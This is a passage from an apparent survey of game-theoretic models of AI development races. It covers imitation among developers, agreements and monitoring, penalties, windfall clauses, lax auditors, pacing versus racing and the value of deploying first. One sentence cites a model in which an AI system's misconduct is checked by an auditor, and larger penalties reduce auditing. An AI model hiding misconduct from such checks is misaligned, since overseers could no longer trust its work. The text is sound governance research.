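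Laboratories can also think ahead, so two of them might stay careful in the stag-hunt range, where imitators probably would not. They might also use strategies that the modeller left out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a developer that opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs an evolutionary model with this addition, and the new strategy is the most common when the maximum risk is 60%, while always unsafe is most common at 10% and conditionally safe at 90%. So the prediction at intermediate risks depends on which strategies the modeller allows.

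Imitation seems to better describe how habits spread through a wide industry, where companies can watch many competitors over several product cycles. For a few laboratories making a small number of very large decisions, the model is mainly useful as a warning that copying a successful rival can lead to a worse result than reasoning would.

### If a setback harms everyone

The main model treats a setback as a private risk, so the hasty developer loses its payoff and a careful rival loses nothing. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts defend this by arguing that every party bears the risk in models of climate change, whereas the winner of an AI race gains an advantage over the others and takes on more of the risk itself. They add that nuclear powers are not usually in direct danger from their own arsenals, but the creator of a powerful AI may be.

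In their supplementary analysis, Han and colleagues let a hasty developer's setback also reduce a careful rival's payoff by a fraction γ. At γ = 0 only the hasty developer bears the loss, and at γ = 1 the careful rival loses everything too. In the near race, both thresholds stay the same, because a careful developer who meets a hasty one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing else to lose.

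In the distant race, sharing the harm makes haste more common. Without inspection, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the imitation threshold for conditional safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and for always safe from 0.64 to 0.74. Careful developers are harmed by their rivals' risks, so others are less likely to copy them. The welfare threshold stays at 0.5 because γ matters only when a careful developer meets a hasty one. Han and colleagues consider the change an improvement because conditional developers no longer avoid risks that are worth taking on average.

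The shared risk is still limited, because a setback can take no more than a developer's earnings and affects only the two developers in that race. Suppose a disaster also takes from every developer in the population ten times what a careful one earns in a near race, and that it happens with probability *p_r* if everyone is hasty. With *s* = 1.5, the welfare threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.04. The imitation threshold stays at 0.78, because the extra loss is the same for everyone and cancels out when developers compare payoffs, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

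The dilemma zone then covers nearly three-quarters of all possible risks. A laboratory that reasoned about consequences would at least count the danger it added by rushing, which is slight among 100 developers but substantial among four. An imitator would overlook this danger in both cases.

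## Agreements, penalties and rewards in the models

In the repeated races above, imitation can lead developers to rush even when they would all earn more by being careful. An agreement might prevent this. A modeller who includes one has to specify who may join, what they promise, how others notice a breach and what the violator loses.

The terms of agreements and the consequences of breaking them vary widely between models. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, two states promise to pause research that makes their AI more capable, and a state that catches the other cheating can resume the race. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two developers promise each other to take precautions, and one that breaks its promise loses speed. Firms can also agree to share their profits without promising any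 precautions.

### When cheating pays

A developer that cares only about its own payoff keeps its promise if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. The penalty includes everything the developer loses by being caught, such as its rival's continued restraint.

Suppose two developers agree to run tests that take three months. Each is equally likely to finish at any time in the next 24 months, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. A developer that skips the tests gets a three-month head start, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% and its expected prize by about 12. An inspector catches half of all cheats and fines them 40, but lets them keep their lead. The expected fine is therefore 20, which is more than a developer gains by cheating.

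Now suppose that the race speeds up and each developer will finish within six months. The same head start raises a cheat's chance of winning to 88%, a gain of about 38, so the expected fine of 20 no longer deters cheating. With these numbers, the fine fails to deter cheating when the finishing period is shorter than about 13 months. To deter it in the six-month race, the inspector would have to catch 94% of cheats or raise the fine to 75.

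A faster race can also leave less time to detect a breach. In Gan's main example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other detects the breach and resumes racing. Successful cheating therefore yields 0.7 more than pausing, while being caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

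Monitoring has to detect a cheating follower before it catches up with the paused leader. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But both states keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Maintaining the 32% chance of detection then takes about twice as much monitoring per month, which the states must pay for.

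In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to its parties after month 18.9. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, that point comes at month 10.9 instead. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the problem would arise in any pause that lets computing power grow while the cost of monitoring and the gains from cooperation stay the same.

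The threat to resume racing must also be credible. Gan considers a scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race it, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible. Rising monitoring costs make the agreement unworkable again after month 10.4.

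*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a more hopeful estimate. It assumes that each side values winning at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. A perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. The estimate depends heavily on the 75% limit, and a faster race could raise the first defector's chance of winning.

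### Penalties and rewards that change speed

Losing market income hardly deters a hasty developer in a near race, so *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* considers penalties and rewards that change developers' speed. A *punisher* always takes precautions. If its rival skipped them in the previous round, the punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival down. A *rewarder* also takes precautions, and gives up some of its own speed to help a careful rival go faster.

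Han and colleagues suggest that real developers could punish a rival by refusing to share knowledge with it or by damaging its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. They also mention cyber-attacks. Developers could reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge and experience.

As before, careful developers move at speed 1 and hasty ones at 1.5. Without penalties, imitation favours care only if the risk of a setback, *p_r*, is above 0.78. If punishment takes *x* from the speed of both developers, this threshold falls to about 1 − 1/(4.5 − 2*x*) in a long enough near race. At *x* = 1, the threshold is 0.60, the punisher stops, and its rival moves at a third of its former speed. At *x* = 1.5, neither developer makes progress, and imitation favours punishers throughout the dilemma zone.

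Such costly punishment works partly because the model counts payoffs per round. When *x* is below 1.5, the hasty developer still wins the whole prize, but later. If the prize counted only once and delay caused no loss, slowing the winner without letting the careful developer overtake would have no effect.

Punishment that slows the punisher only a little works better, but it can also discourage useful speed. If a careful developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to cut a hasty rival's by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the careful developer wins. Imitation then favours punishers over hasty developers at any level of risk. At *p_r* = 0.1, however, a population of hasty developers would earn 67.5 each per round from the prize, while careful ones earn 50. Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation, again judging only by developers' earnings.

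Punishers may not last, either. Once everyone is careful, developers that never punish earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance. Hasty developers can then return.

For rewards, the threshold is 1 − (1 + boost − cost)/4.5, where the boost is the speed that the recipient gains and the cost is the speed that the rewarder loses. Rewards therefore help only if the boost exceeds the cost, a condition that does not apply to punishment. If the boost is 3 and the cost is 1.5, imitation favours rewarders over hasty developers when *p_r* is above 0.44. But careful developers who accept rewards without giving any displace the rewarders, and hasty developers can then displace these careful developers. Rewarders are rare in the simulations even when they make haste less common.

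In these simulations, rewards did not slow developers down when the risk was low and speed was beneficial. The study therefore recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is known to be high. But if developers can choose between rewarding and punishing, those who punish displace those who reward, because the punishers accept rewards without giving any. Someone outside the race might therefore have to provide the rewards.

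### Penalties only for those who sign

Han and colleagues look for a way to punish developers for rushing that doesn't require knowing the risk. Before each race, two developers can commit to taking precautions in every round, but the commitment takes effect only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then skips precautions may be punished, while one that refuses can skip them without punishment.

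Developers have a reason to sign because signatories take precautions only if their rival has also signed. A developer that refuses therefore cannot take the whole prize from a careful opponent. Ignoring the small cost of committing, two signatories in a near race each earn 50 per round from the prize. A developer that refuses earns 75(1 − *p_r*), because both developers then skip precautions. Signing is therefore better when *p_r* is above 0.33, which is also the welfare threshold.

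At *p_r* = 0.6, a developer that refuses to sign earns 30, so it does better by signing. At *p_r* = 0.1, it earns 67.5 by refusing, and nobody punishes it. Penalties limited to signatories can therefore avoid over-regulation without requiring a regulator to estimate the risk. Developers still need a reasonable idea of what they will earn, or enough experience to learn it by copying others.

A developer can also sign an agreement and then break it. If a punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to lower the cheat's by 1, the cheat loses the race. If both lose 1, the cheat still wins, but more slowly, and imitation favours cheats over punishers when *p_r* is below about 0.60. Han and colleagues find that some cheats persist when punishment is inefficient. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another penalty.

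An outside institution, such as the European Union, could punish cheats instead. This gives similar results, although the model does not include the institution's costs. For a cheat to lose to a careful signatory, the penalty must reduce the cheat's speed to below 1, which is the signatory's speed. The more precautions slow developers down, the larger the penalty must be.

Voluntary commitments fail to protect outsiders when developers do not suffer all the harm from a disaster. If a disaster harms every developer in the population, as in the example at the end of the previous section, the group is better off if everyone takes care, even when the risk is much lower. But imitators overlook the shared loss, so they still tend to refuse to sign when *p_r* is below 0.33.

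### Sharing the winner's profits

A *windfall clause* commits a developer to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2013 race model. They have it take effect only if every firm signs, and they assume that the winner pays.

Sharing can make losing less bad, because a losing firm may value the winner's donations more than the winner's profits. Let τ (tau) be the share of the prize that firms promise to donate if they win. *Donation enmity*, *f*, measures how much less a firm values the donations than keeping the whole prize. It ranges from 0, where the firm values both equally, to 1, where it values the donations no more than a disaster. A safe victory is then worth 1 − τ*f* to the winner and (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *f*) to a loser.

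With *e* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4 and half the prize pledged, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 and the loser's rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Firms then behave as if their enmity were *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*f*), or about 0.31, instead of 0.5. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64.

In the main example, there are two firms, capabilities range from 0 to 2, *e* is 0.5, and the firms learn everyone's capability only after deciding whether to sign. With *f* at 0.4, the model gives these results:

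| Share pledged | Disaster probability | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0% | 0.600 |

Pledging half the prize leaves the firms slightly worse off than having no clause, but pledging all of it makes them better off because it removes the risk of disaster. They will accept a full pledge only if *f* is about 0.4 or less. With five firms, the race without a clause is more dangerous, and the limit rises to about 0.67. The firms would then sign even if they somewhat preferred a rival's victory to giving the prize away.

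The clause is less effective if each firm knows only its own capability. In the two-firm example, the probability of disaster falls from 19% without a clause to about 8% when firms pledge almost everything. It stays above zero for the same reason that very low enmity did not make such a race safe in the 2013 model.

Bova and colleagues also consider firms that know everyone's capability before they negotiate. A leader that would choose safety level *s* without a clause can benefit from some clause if *s* is below 1 and *f* is at most 1/(1 + *s*). A leader that is 0.2 ahead would take complete precautions if it pledged 71% of the prize, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.71. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead already takes complete precautions, so it gains nothing by signing.

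They conclude that firms will rarely want to abandon a clause they signed earlier. That seems too optimistic for a full pledge. In the main example, the clause gives the leader 0.6. Without it, a leader more than 0.3 ahead would get more, and leads that large occur in 72% of races. Such leaders would prefer to scrap the clause, even though signing was rational when nobody knew who would lead. The clause therefore needs a court or other authority that can hold the winner to its promise, and a developer with an extremely powerful AI might be able to resist that authority.

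### When auditors don't do their job

So far, somebody has been willing to make the effort to detect cheating, but auditors may save money by not looking. In the 24-month race above, the gain from cheating was 12 and the fine was 40, so if audits always find breaches, a developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of an audit is 30%. If an audit costs the auditor 1 and catching a cheat earns it 10, the auditor is willing to audit only when at least 10% of developers cheat. In equilibrium, auditors audit 30% of the time and 10% of developers cheat.

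If the fine doubles to 80, auditors need to inspect only 15% of the time to make developers indifferent between cheating and complying, and 10% still cheat. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks its work. A larger penalty reduces auditing, while the amount of misconduct depends on the auditor's payoffs. Researchers have debated whether this result holds when the game repeats or has more players.

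In this simple game, a larger reward for catching cheats would reduce cheating. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, reach a different conclusion because the companies in their model see how thorough a regulator is before deciding whether to take precautions. They model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators to check that they meet government targets. A thorough regulator incurs a cost of 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one avoids the cost but catches nobody.

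If the government pays only for catching unsafe companies, a thorough regulator can deter misconduct and earn nothing, because it has nobody to catch. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies stop taking precautions. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the payment back if they miss a breach. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough regulator that deters misconduct keeps 0.2 after costs, while a lax one loses its payment and gets 0. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is a lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company.

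The payment to the regulator can also be too high. When haste is attractive enough, companies skip precautions even under a thorough regulator. The regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both of the two unsafe companies, which happens 36% of the time. At a payment of 1.2, being thorough would lose it money, so it becomes lax. Above about 2.8, it would remain thorough and penalise companies even where their speed benefits the industry. This over-regulation matters less if a disaster would also seriously harm the public, so a higher payment may then be justified.

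This scheme works only if the government can find the breaches that private regulators miss, and governments may also neglect their duties. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models AI-generated misinformation and finds that government regulators tend towards inaction as the cost of regulation rises. They regulate more if they benefit from doing so or if inaction damages their reputation.

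Users might provide some of that pressure. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models developers, regulators and users, including users who trust AI only when regulators are effective. Such users give regulators a further reason to do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to the same three groups. This pressure can fail if people cannot tell a careful regulator from a lax one, for example because neither has reported any breaches.

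## When leaders pause and when they keep racing

Developers who can watch each other and change speed might hold back without the promises and penalties that agreements usually depend on, if each expects the other to respond to what it does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would do this. They wrote it in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development.

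Firms in this model don't choose how many tests to run. They neglect safety by developing faster than safety work can follow.

### A race against a moving threshold

Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change this speed at any time. A *safety threshold* represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

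There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a *hazard*, λ (lambda), the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm with capability *x*, whose rival has capability *y*, earns profit at the rate exp(α*x* − β*y*), where α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit and β measures how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β for the value of an endless race to be finite.

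The examples below use *g* = 0.5, α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and *r* = 0.10, with time in years. With these values, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%.

Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold move with it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader may wait immediately, race a little further and then wait, or race forever if it would lose too much by waiting.

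### Pacing together or racing together

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, no disaster occurs and their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β), so each firm's profit stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of current profit.

If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. Joint racing is therefore worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). The discount rate *r* cancels because it appears in the denominators of both values.

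With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the crossover is at a hazard of 0.02 per year. At that hazard, a race has an 18% chance of ending in disaster within ten years, and is certain to end in disaster if nobody ever stops. Just below the crossover, the firms still prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

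### Three ranges of risk

Neither firm can choose joint pacing alone, so the model has another cutoff for slowing down alone. If a leader at the threshold, whose rival always races, slows to speed *g* for a short time, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the hazard λ. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.05 in the example. The cutoff for joint pacing is lower because when both firms slow down, each also suffers less from the other's progress.

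| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.02, the firms cannot use threats or rewards to sustain permanent pacing. A firm that always races gets at least 14.3 in the first row whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only makes racing more profitable. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome when they start tied at the threshold.

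Between 0.02 and 0.05, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. In one of the paper's examples, a leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing.

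Above 0.05, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium. A leader at the threshold slows down even if it expects its rival to race. A firm whose rival is pacing has no reason to break away, because the extra growth is worth less than the hazard it would create. In Gan's model of a research pause, the threat to resume racing was not credible when the risk of catastrophe was very high, so cheating went unpunished. In the present model, firms don't need that threat at high risk, because a firm that broke away would lose more than it gained.

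Stronger rivalry does not necessarily make pacing harder. Raising β from 0.06 to 0.09 lowers the cutoff for joint pacing from 0.02 to 0.005, because each firm's progress almost cancels the benefit of the other's. The other cutoff stays at 0.05, so the firms may race over a wider range where both would be better off pacing.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less speed by staying at the threshold. At a hazard of 0.03, the firms cannot sustain pacing if *g* is below 0.25. A race that drew researchers away from safety work could therefore make a later slowdown harder, although the model leaves this out by fixing *g*. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work moves almost as fast as development, because the racers pull away from the threshold slowly.

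Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. When *r* + λ is less than α and both racing and pacing are equilibria, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms can do better than under pacing by taking turns at risky development, with one holding back while the other goes ahead.

### Pausing too late

If a firm is already above the threshold when it pauses, its existing system remains hazardous until safety work catches up, and its profits don't grow in the meantime. If the wait would be too long, two firms that are level with each other do better to keep racing.

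With a constant hazard of 0.03, level firms will pause only if safety work can catch up within about 2.6 years. Because *g* is 0.5, racing at full speed opens a gap that large in the same time. Firms that would have paced from the start may therefore refuse to pause after three years of racing, even though the hazard has not changed. At a hazard of 0.06, level firms will wait up to 6.9 years. Even in the range where the racing strategy fails, firms that start far enough above the threshold still race forever.

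### When rivals cannot see internal progress

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than they offer to customers. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a system and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the system earns no money, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

If one firm secretly switches from pacing to racing, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are at full speed. The firm that cheated therefore keeps some of its advantage until a disaster occurs.

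In the example with a hazard of 0.03, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 4.8 years. With a lag that long, a cheat would gain a lead of 2.4 and earn 15% more than it would in a level race. If the hazard were 0.021, just above the cutoff for joint pacing, the longest workable lag would be about five months. These times depend on the assumed rates. If profit growth, discounting and the hazard were all ten times as high, the 4.8-year limit would fall to about six months.

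When risk is outside the middle range, the length of the lag doesn't affect whether firms can sustain pacing. Below that range, they cannot sustain it even with a very short lag, and above it, they can sustain it however long the lag is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could make pacing easier by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example through an independent evaluator inside the company. In some one-shot models, developers hurried when they learned that a rival was close. But in their model, disclosure helps because a firm can respond to what it sees, and its rival knows this in advance.

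### If a firm cannot restart

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop, after which they can never restart. A disaster occurs if the leading firm crosses an unknown danger point, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

Suppose profits depend on capability as before, the hazard rises over time, and each firm immediately sees when the other stops. The firms would jointly prefer to stop when the hazard reached α − β, or 0.04 with the earlier figures. But if one stopped then, the other would continue alone until the hazard reached α, or 0.10. So in equilibrium, both continue until the hazard reaches 0.10.

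In these models, it is easier to get both firms to hold back at an early stage if they can reverse a pause than if they must shut down their projects permanently, though a permanent shutdown might look like a stronger commitment. If *g* is close to 0 in the other model, pacing at the threshold is almost a complete pause, and the firms can sustain it once the hazard reaches about 0.04. A firm that has paused can start again if its rival doesn't join it, so the rival has less to gain by carrying on.

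Slow detection makes a permanent stop even harder. In an example in *Racing to Ruin*, an immediate joint stop is worth 10 per unit of current profit, while an endless race is worth only 1.18. Yet the endless race is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The hazard of disaster is 1 per unit of time, so with an average delay of 15 units, there is about a 94% chance that disaster strikes before the other firm notices and stops too. The firms may also reach an equilibrium in which both stop, but nothing forces them to do so.

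Faster monitoring can temporarily make matters worse if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop:

- If detection takes 3 units of time on average, both firms stopping at the start is an equilibrium, although racing to disaster is another.
- If it takes 1 unit, only racing to disaster remains. Each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and since both wait, neither ever gets it.
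- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a joint stop impossible, while a larger one would make restraint possible again. The 8% figure is low because a joint stop is worth much more than a race in this example.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Fear of coming second has a much stronger effect in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first written in December 2025. In the model, two states will soon be able to deploy general AI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Deploying the system costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the prize is worth *V*. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*, whichever deployed it.

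The state that deploys first expects a payoff of π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. Both bear the same expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, so going first is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, let *V* be 30, π 0.8, *I* 10 and *D* 100. The state that deploys first expects a payoff of −6 and the other expects −20, so each prefers to go first even though it expects a loss. Deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 37.5, but a state that fears coming second will deploy once *V* is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. If *D* rises to 300, the payoffs fall to −46 and −60, but going first is still better by 14. The upper end of the region rises to 87.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without delaying deployment.

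Tan assumes that a state's rival will accelerate no matter what the state does, because the race is already under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this kind of assumption, arguing that no actor is certain to race, that holding back makes an opponent substantially less likely to race, and that racing is in an actor's interest only if the opponent races too.

Both states in the example would do better if they both waited. Suppose that more safety research would raise π to 0.95, and that each state would then have an even chance of deploying first. Ignoring the delay, each would expect 4.25, compared with −6 from deploying first now. But a state that deployed just before the agreed date would be certain of the prize and expect 13.5. Its rival, expecting this, would deploy slightly earlier, and by the same reasoning the date would keep getting earlier. Tan's assumption about the rival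 is therefore much more reasonable if one deployment settles the whole contest than if the other state can respond.

### Which assumptions matter

A disaster harms both players in Tan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Their conclusions differ largely because one player's restraint reduces the danger only in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, there is no hazard while the leader stays at the threshold and its rival remains behind. In Tan's model, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system.

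The models also differ in how much a firm gains from a small lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that edges ahead earns slightly more, and its rival can speed up in response. In Tan's model, a firm with the same small lead wins everything and the game ends. Firms can speed up again after slowing down, but they cannot undo deployment.

Sharing the prize changes Tan's result. In the example, if the second state gets 40% of the prize, states deploy only once *V* reaches 62.5, the same point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. If they share the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first just to avoid coming second.

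A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys would also break the cancellation. Tan calculates that the penalty should be 2*D*, or 200 in the example, and proposes that states post the money in advance. He acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he expects the measure to work best against smaller disasters. In his formula, the state pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, but he also says that a state should forfeit the money if it deploys without a safety certificate. Under that rule, a penalty of 40 would be enough in the example, because the state would be certain to lose it.

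Tan expects monitoring to help while both states are far from deployment, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind knows it has time for safety work. But a follower that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Such a follower resembles the highly hostile and capable one in Stafford and colleagues' model. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the follower can still gain something by waiting, such as a guaranteed share of the prize.

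A real race could combine a valuable prize for arriving early with a hazard that grows with speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of each using a calibrated model that includes both.

### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by introducing penalties or prize-sharing. He assumes that the disaster would make states raise their estimate of *D*, which cancels out. Some people instead expect such a disaster to frighten developers into cooperating.

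A warning could even speed up deployment if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. It has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.1 × *D*, because it thinks its system would be less dangerous for everyone. If a warning doubled its estimate of *D* from 50 to 100, the value at which it deploys would fall from 6.25 to 0.

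But after a warning, states might instead conclude that their systems are less likely to be safe than they had thought. In Tan's formula, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4 for both states raises the value at which they deploy from 12.5 to 25. The larger risk of disaster still cancels out, but the lower chance of success makes the prize less attractive. Tan's conclusion therefore applies to news about how bad a disaster would be, and doesn't rule out a delay after news that a disaster is more likely.

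In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evidence of a higher hazard makes restraint easier. If the firms were level at the threshold and a warning raised their estimate of the hazard from 0.01 to 0.03, pacing would become possible, though they might still expect each other to race. An estimate of 0.06 would rule out the racing strategy.

The timing of the warning matters too. After four years of racing from the threshold, safety work would need another four years to catch up. A warning that raised the estimated hazard to 0.03 would come too late, because level firms would accept a wait of only 2.6 years. If the warning raised the estimate to 0.06, they would still be willing to pause.

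## Estimating how much each pressure adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to estimate how much the prize and the shared hazard each matter by building both into one model and removing each separately.

Three laboratories compete in the main scenario. They are impatient, valuing a payoff less the later it comes. Each counts only its own losses from a disaster that would ruin all three, and each wants a commercial prize that is more likely to go to a laboratory that reaches general AI early. Laboratories acting together would also be impatient, so Gan mainly asks how much the shared hazard and the contest for the prize add.

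### From computing power to disaster

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, each laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and total computing power doubles every six months.

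Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power spent on it, so a laboratory needs four times as much to go twice as fast. AI systems also help with the research, and by the end of the period they make the same computing power ten times as productive as at the start. With a research share of 50%, a laboratory finishes in 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about three of those months.

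Halving the research share delays arrival by less than one might expect. Because computing power doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12. By month *T*, a laboratory with a constant research share of *x* percent has therefore accumulated research in proportion to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1). Every laboratory needs the same accumulated total to finish, so comparing it with the 18-month case gives:

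2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If *x* is 25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which uses the same model of takeoff, gives a delay of 7.5 months without that growth.

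The disaster in the model is a permanent loss of control over AI. Some of the hazard comes from running capable systems and accumulates each month they run, while the rest comes from training stronger systems and doesn't depend on how long the training takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies both kinds of hazard by exp(−*S*). At a 5% safety share, a year of work adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts later hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

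Delay gives this knowledge time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. In the main scenario, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the 18 months, so the disaster probability is 1 − exp(−1.39), or 75%. Starting from 18 months, an extra month would cut the total hazard by about 0.11 through added knowledge and add about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net reduction of 0.083 would lower the disaster probability to about 73%.

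### Why a laboratory refuses to wait

A laboratory's existing business is worth 1 unit and the prize is worth 3. A disaster destroys both. When the laboratories are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 2 if there is no disaster. Arriving a month before the others raises a laboratory's chance from 33.3% to 35.0%, which adds 2.5% to its expected payoff. Impatience makes the earlier arrival worth another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.

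Arriving a month earlier also adds to the hazard. The laboratory does only a third of the industry's research, so it adds a third of 0.083, or roughly 0.0275, which lowers its own expected payoff by about 2.75%. The gain and the loss cancel, so none of the three laboratories wants to change its speed. Each ignores the similar loss that its speed imposes on both rivals.

A common rule sets one research share for all three laboratories, and Gan chooses the share that maximises their joint payoff. The laboratories all arrive together, so none gets ahead of the others. Saving a month is then worth only the 0.25% from impatience, while the hazard counts in full. The best rule slows research until one more month of delay would remove only 0.0025 of hazard. The research share is then 0.06%, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the disaster probability to 5.8%.

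A share this small can finish the work only because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months it has grown nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than all the computing power the laboratory had at the start. If that growth slowed, the same research share would take much longer to finish the work.

The laboratories might not have 69 months if a rival does not follow the rule. If they can accept at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule has them put 7.7% of their computing power into research and take 30 months. The probability of disaster is then 47%, so the time limit removes more than half of the rule's benefit.

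### Why the order of removal matters

Gan removes the contest by making the prize a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and removes the effect of shared hazard by having each laboratory count all the harm its own research does to the group. The common rule removes both.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both pressures | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
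| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each laboratory counts all the harm it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

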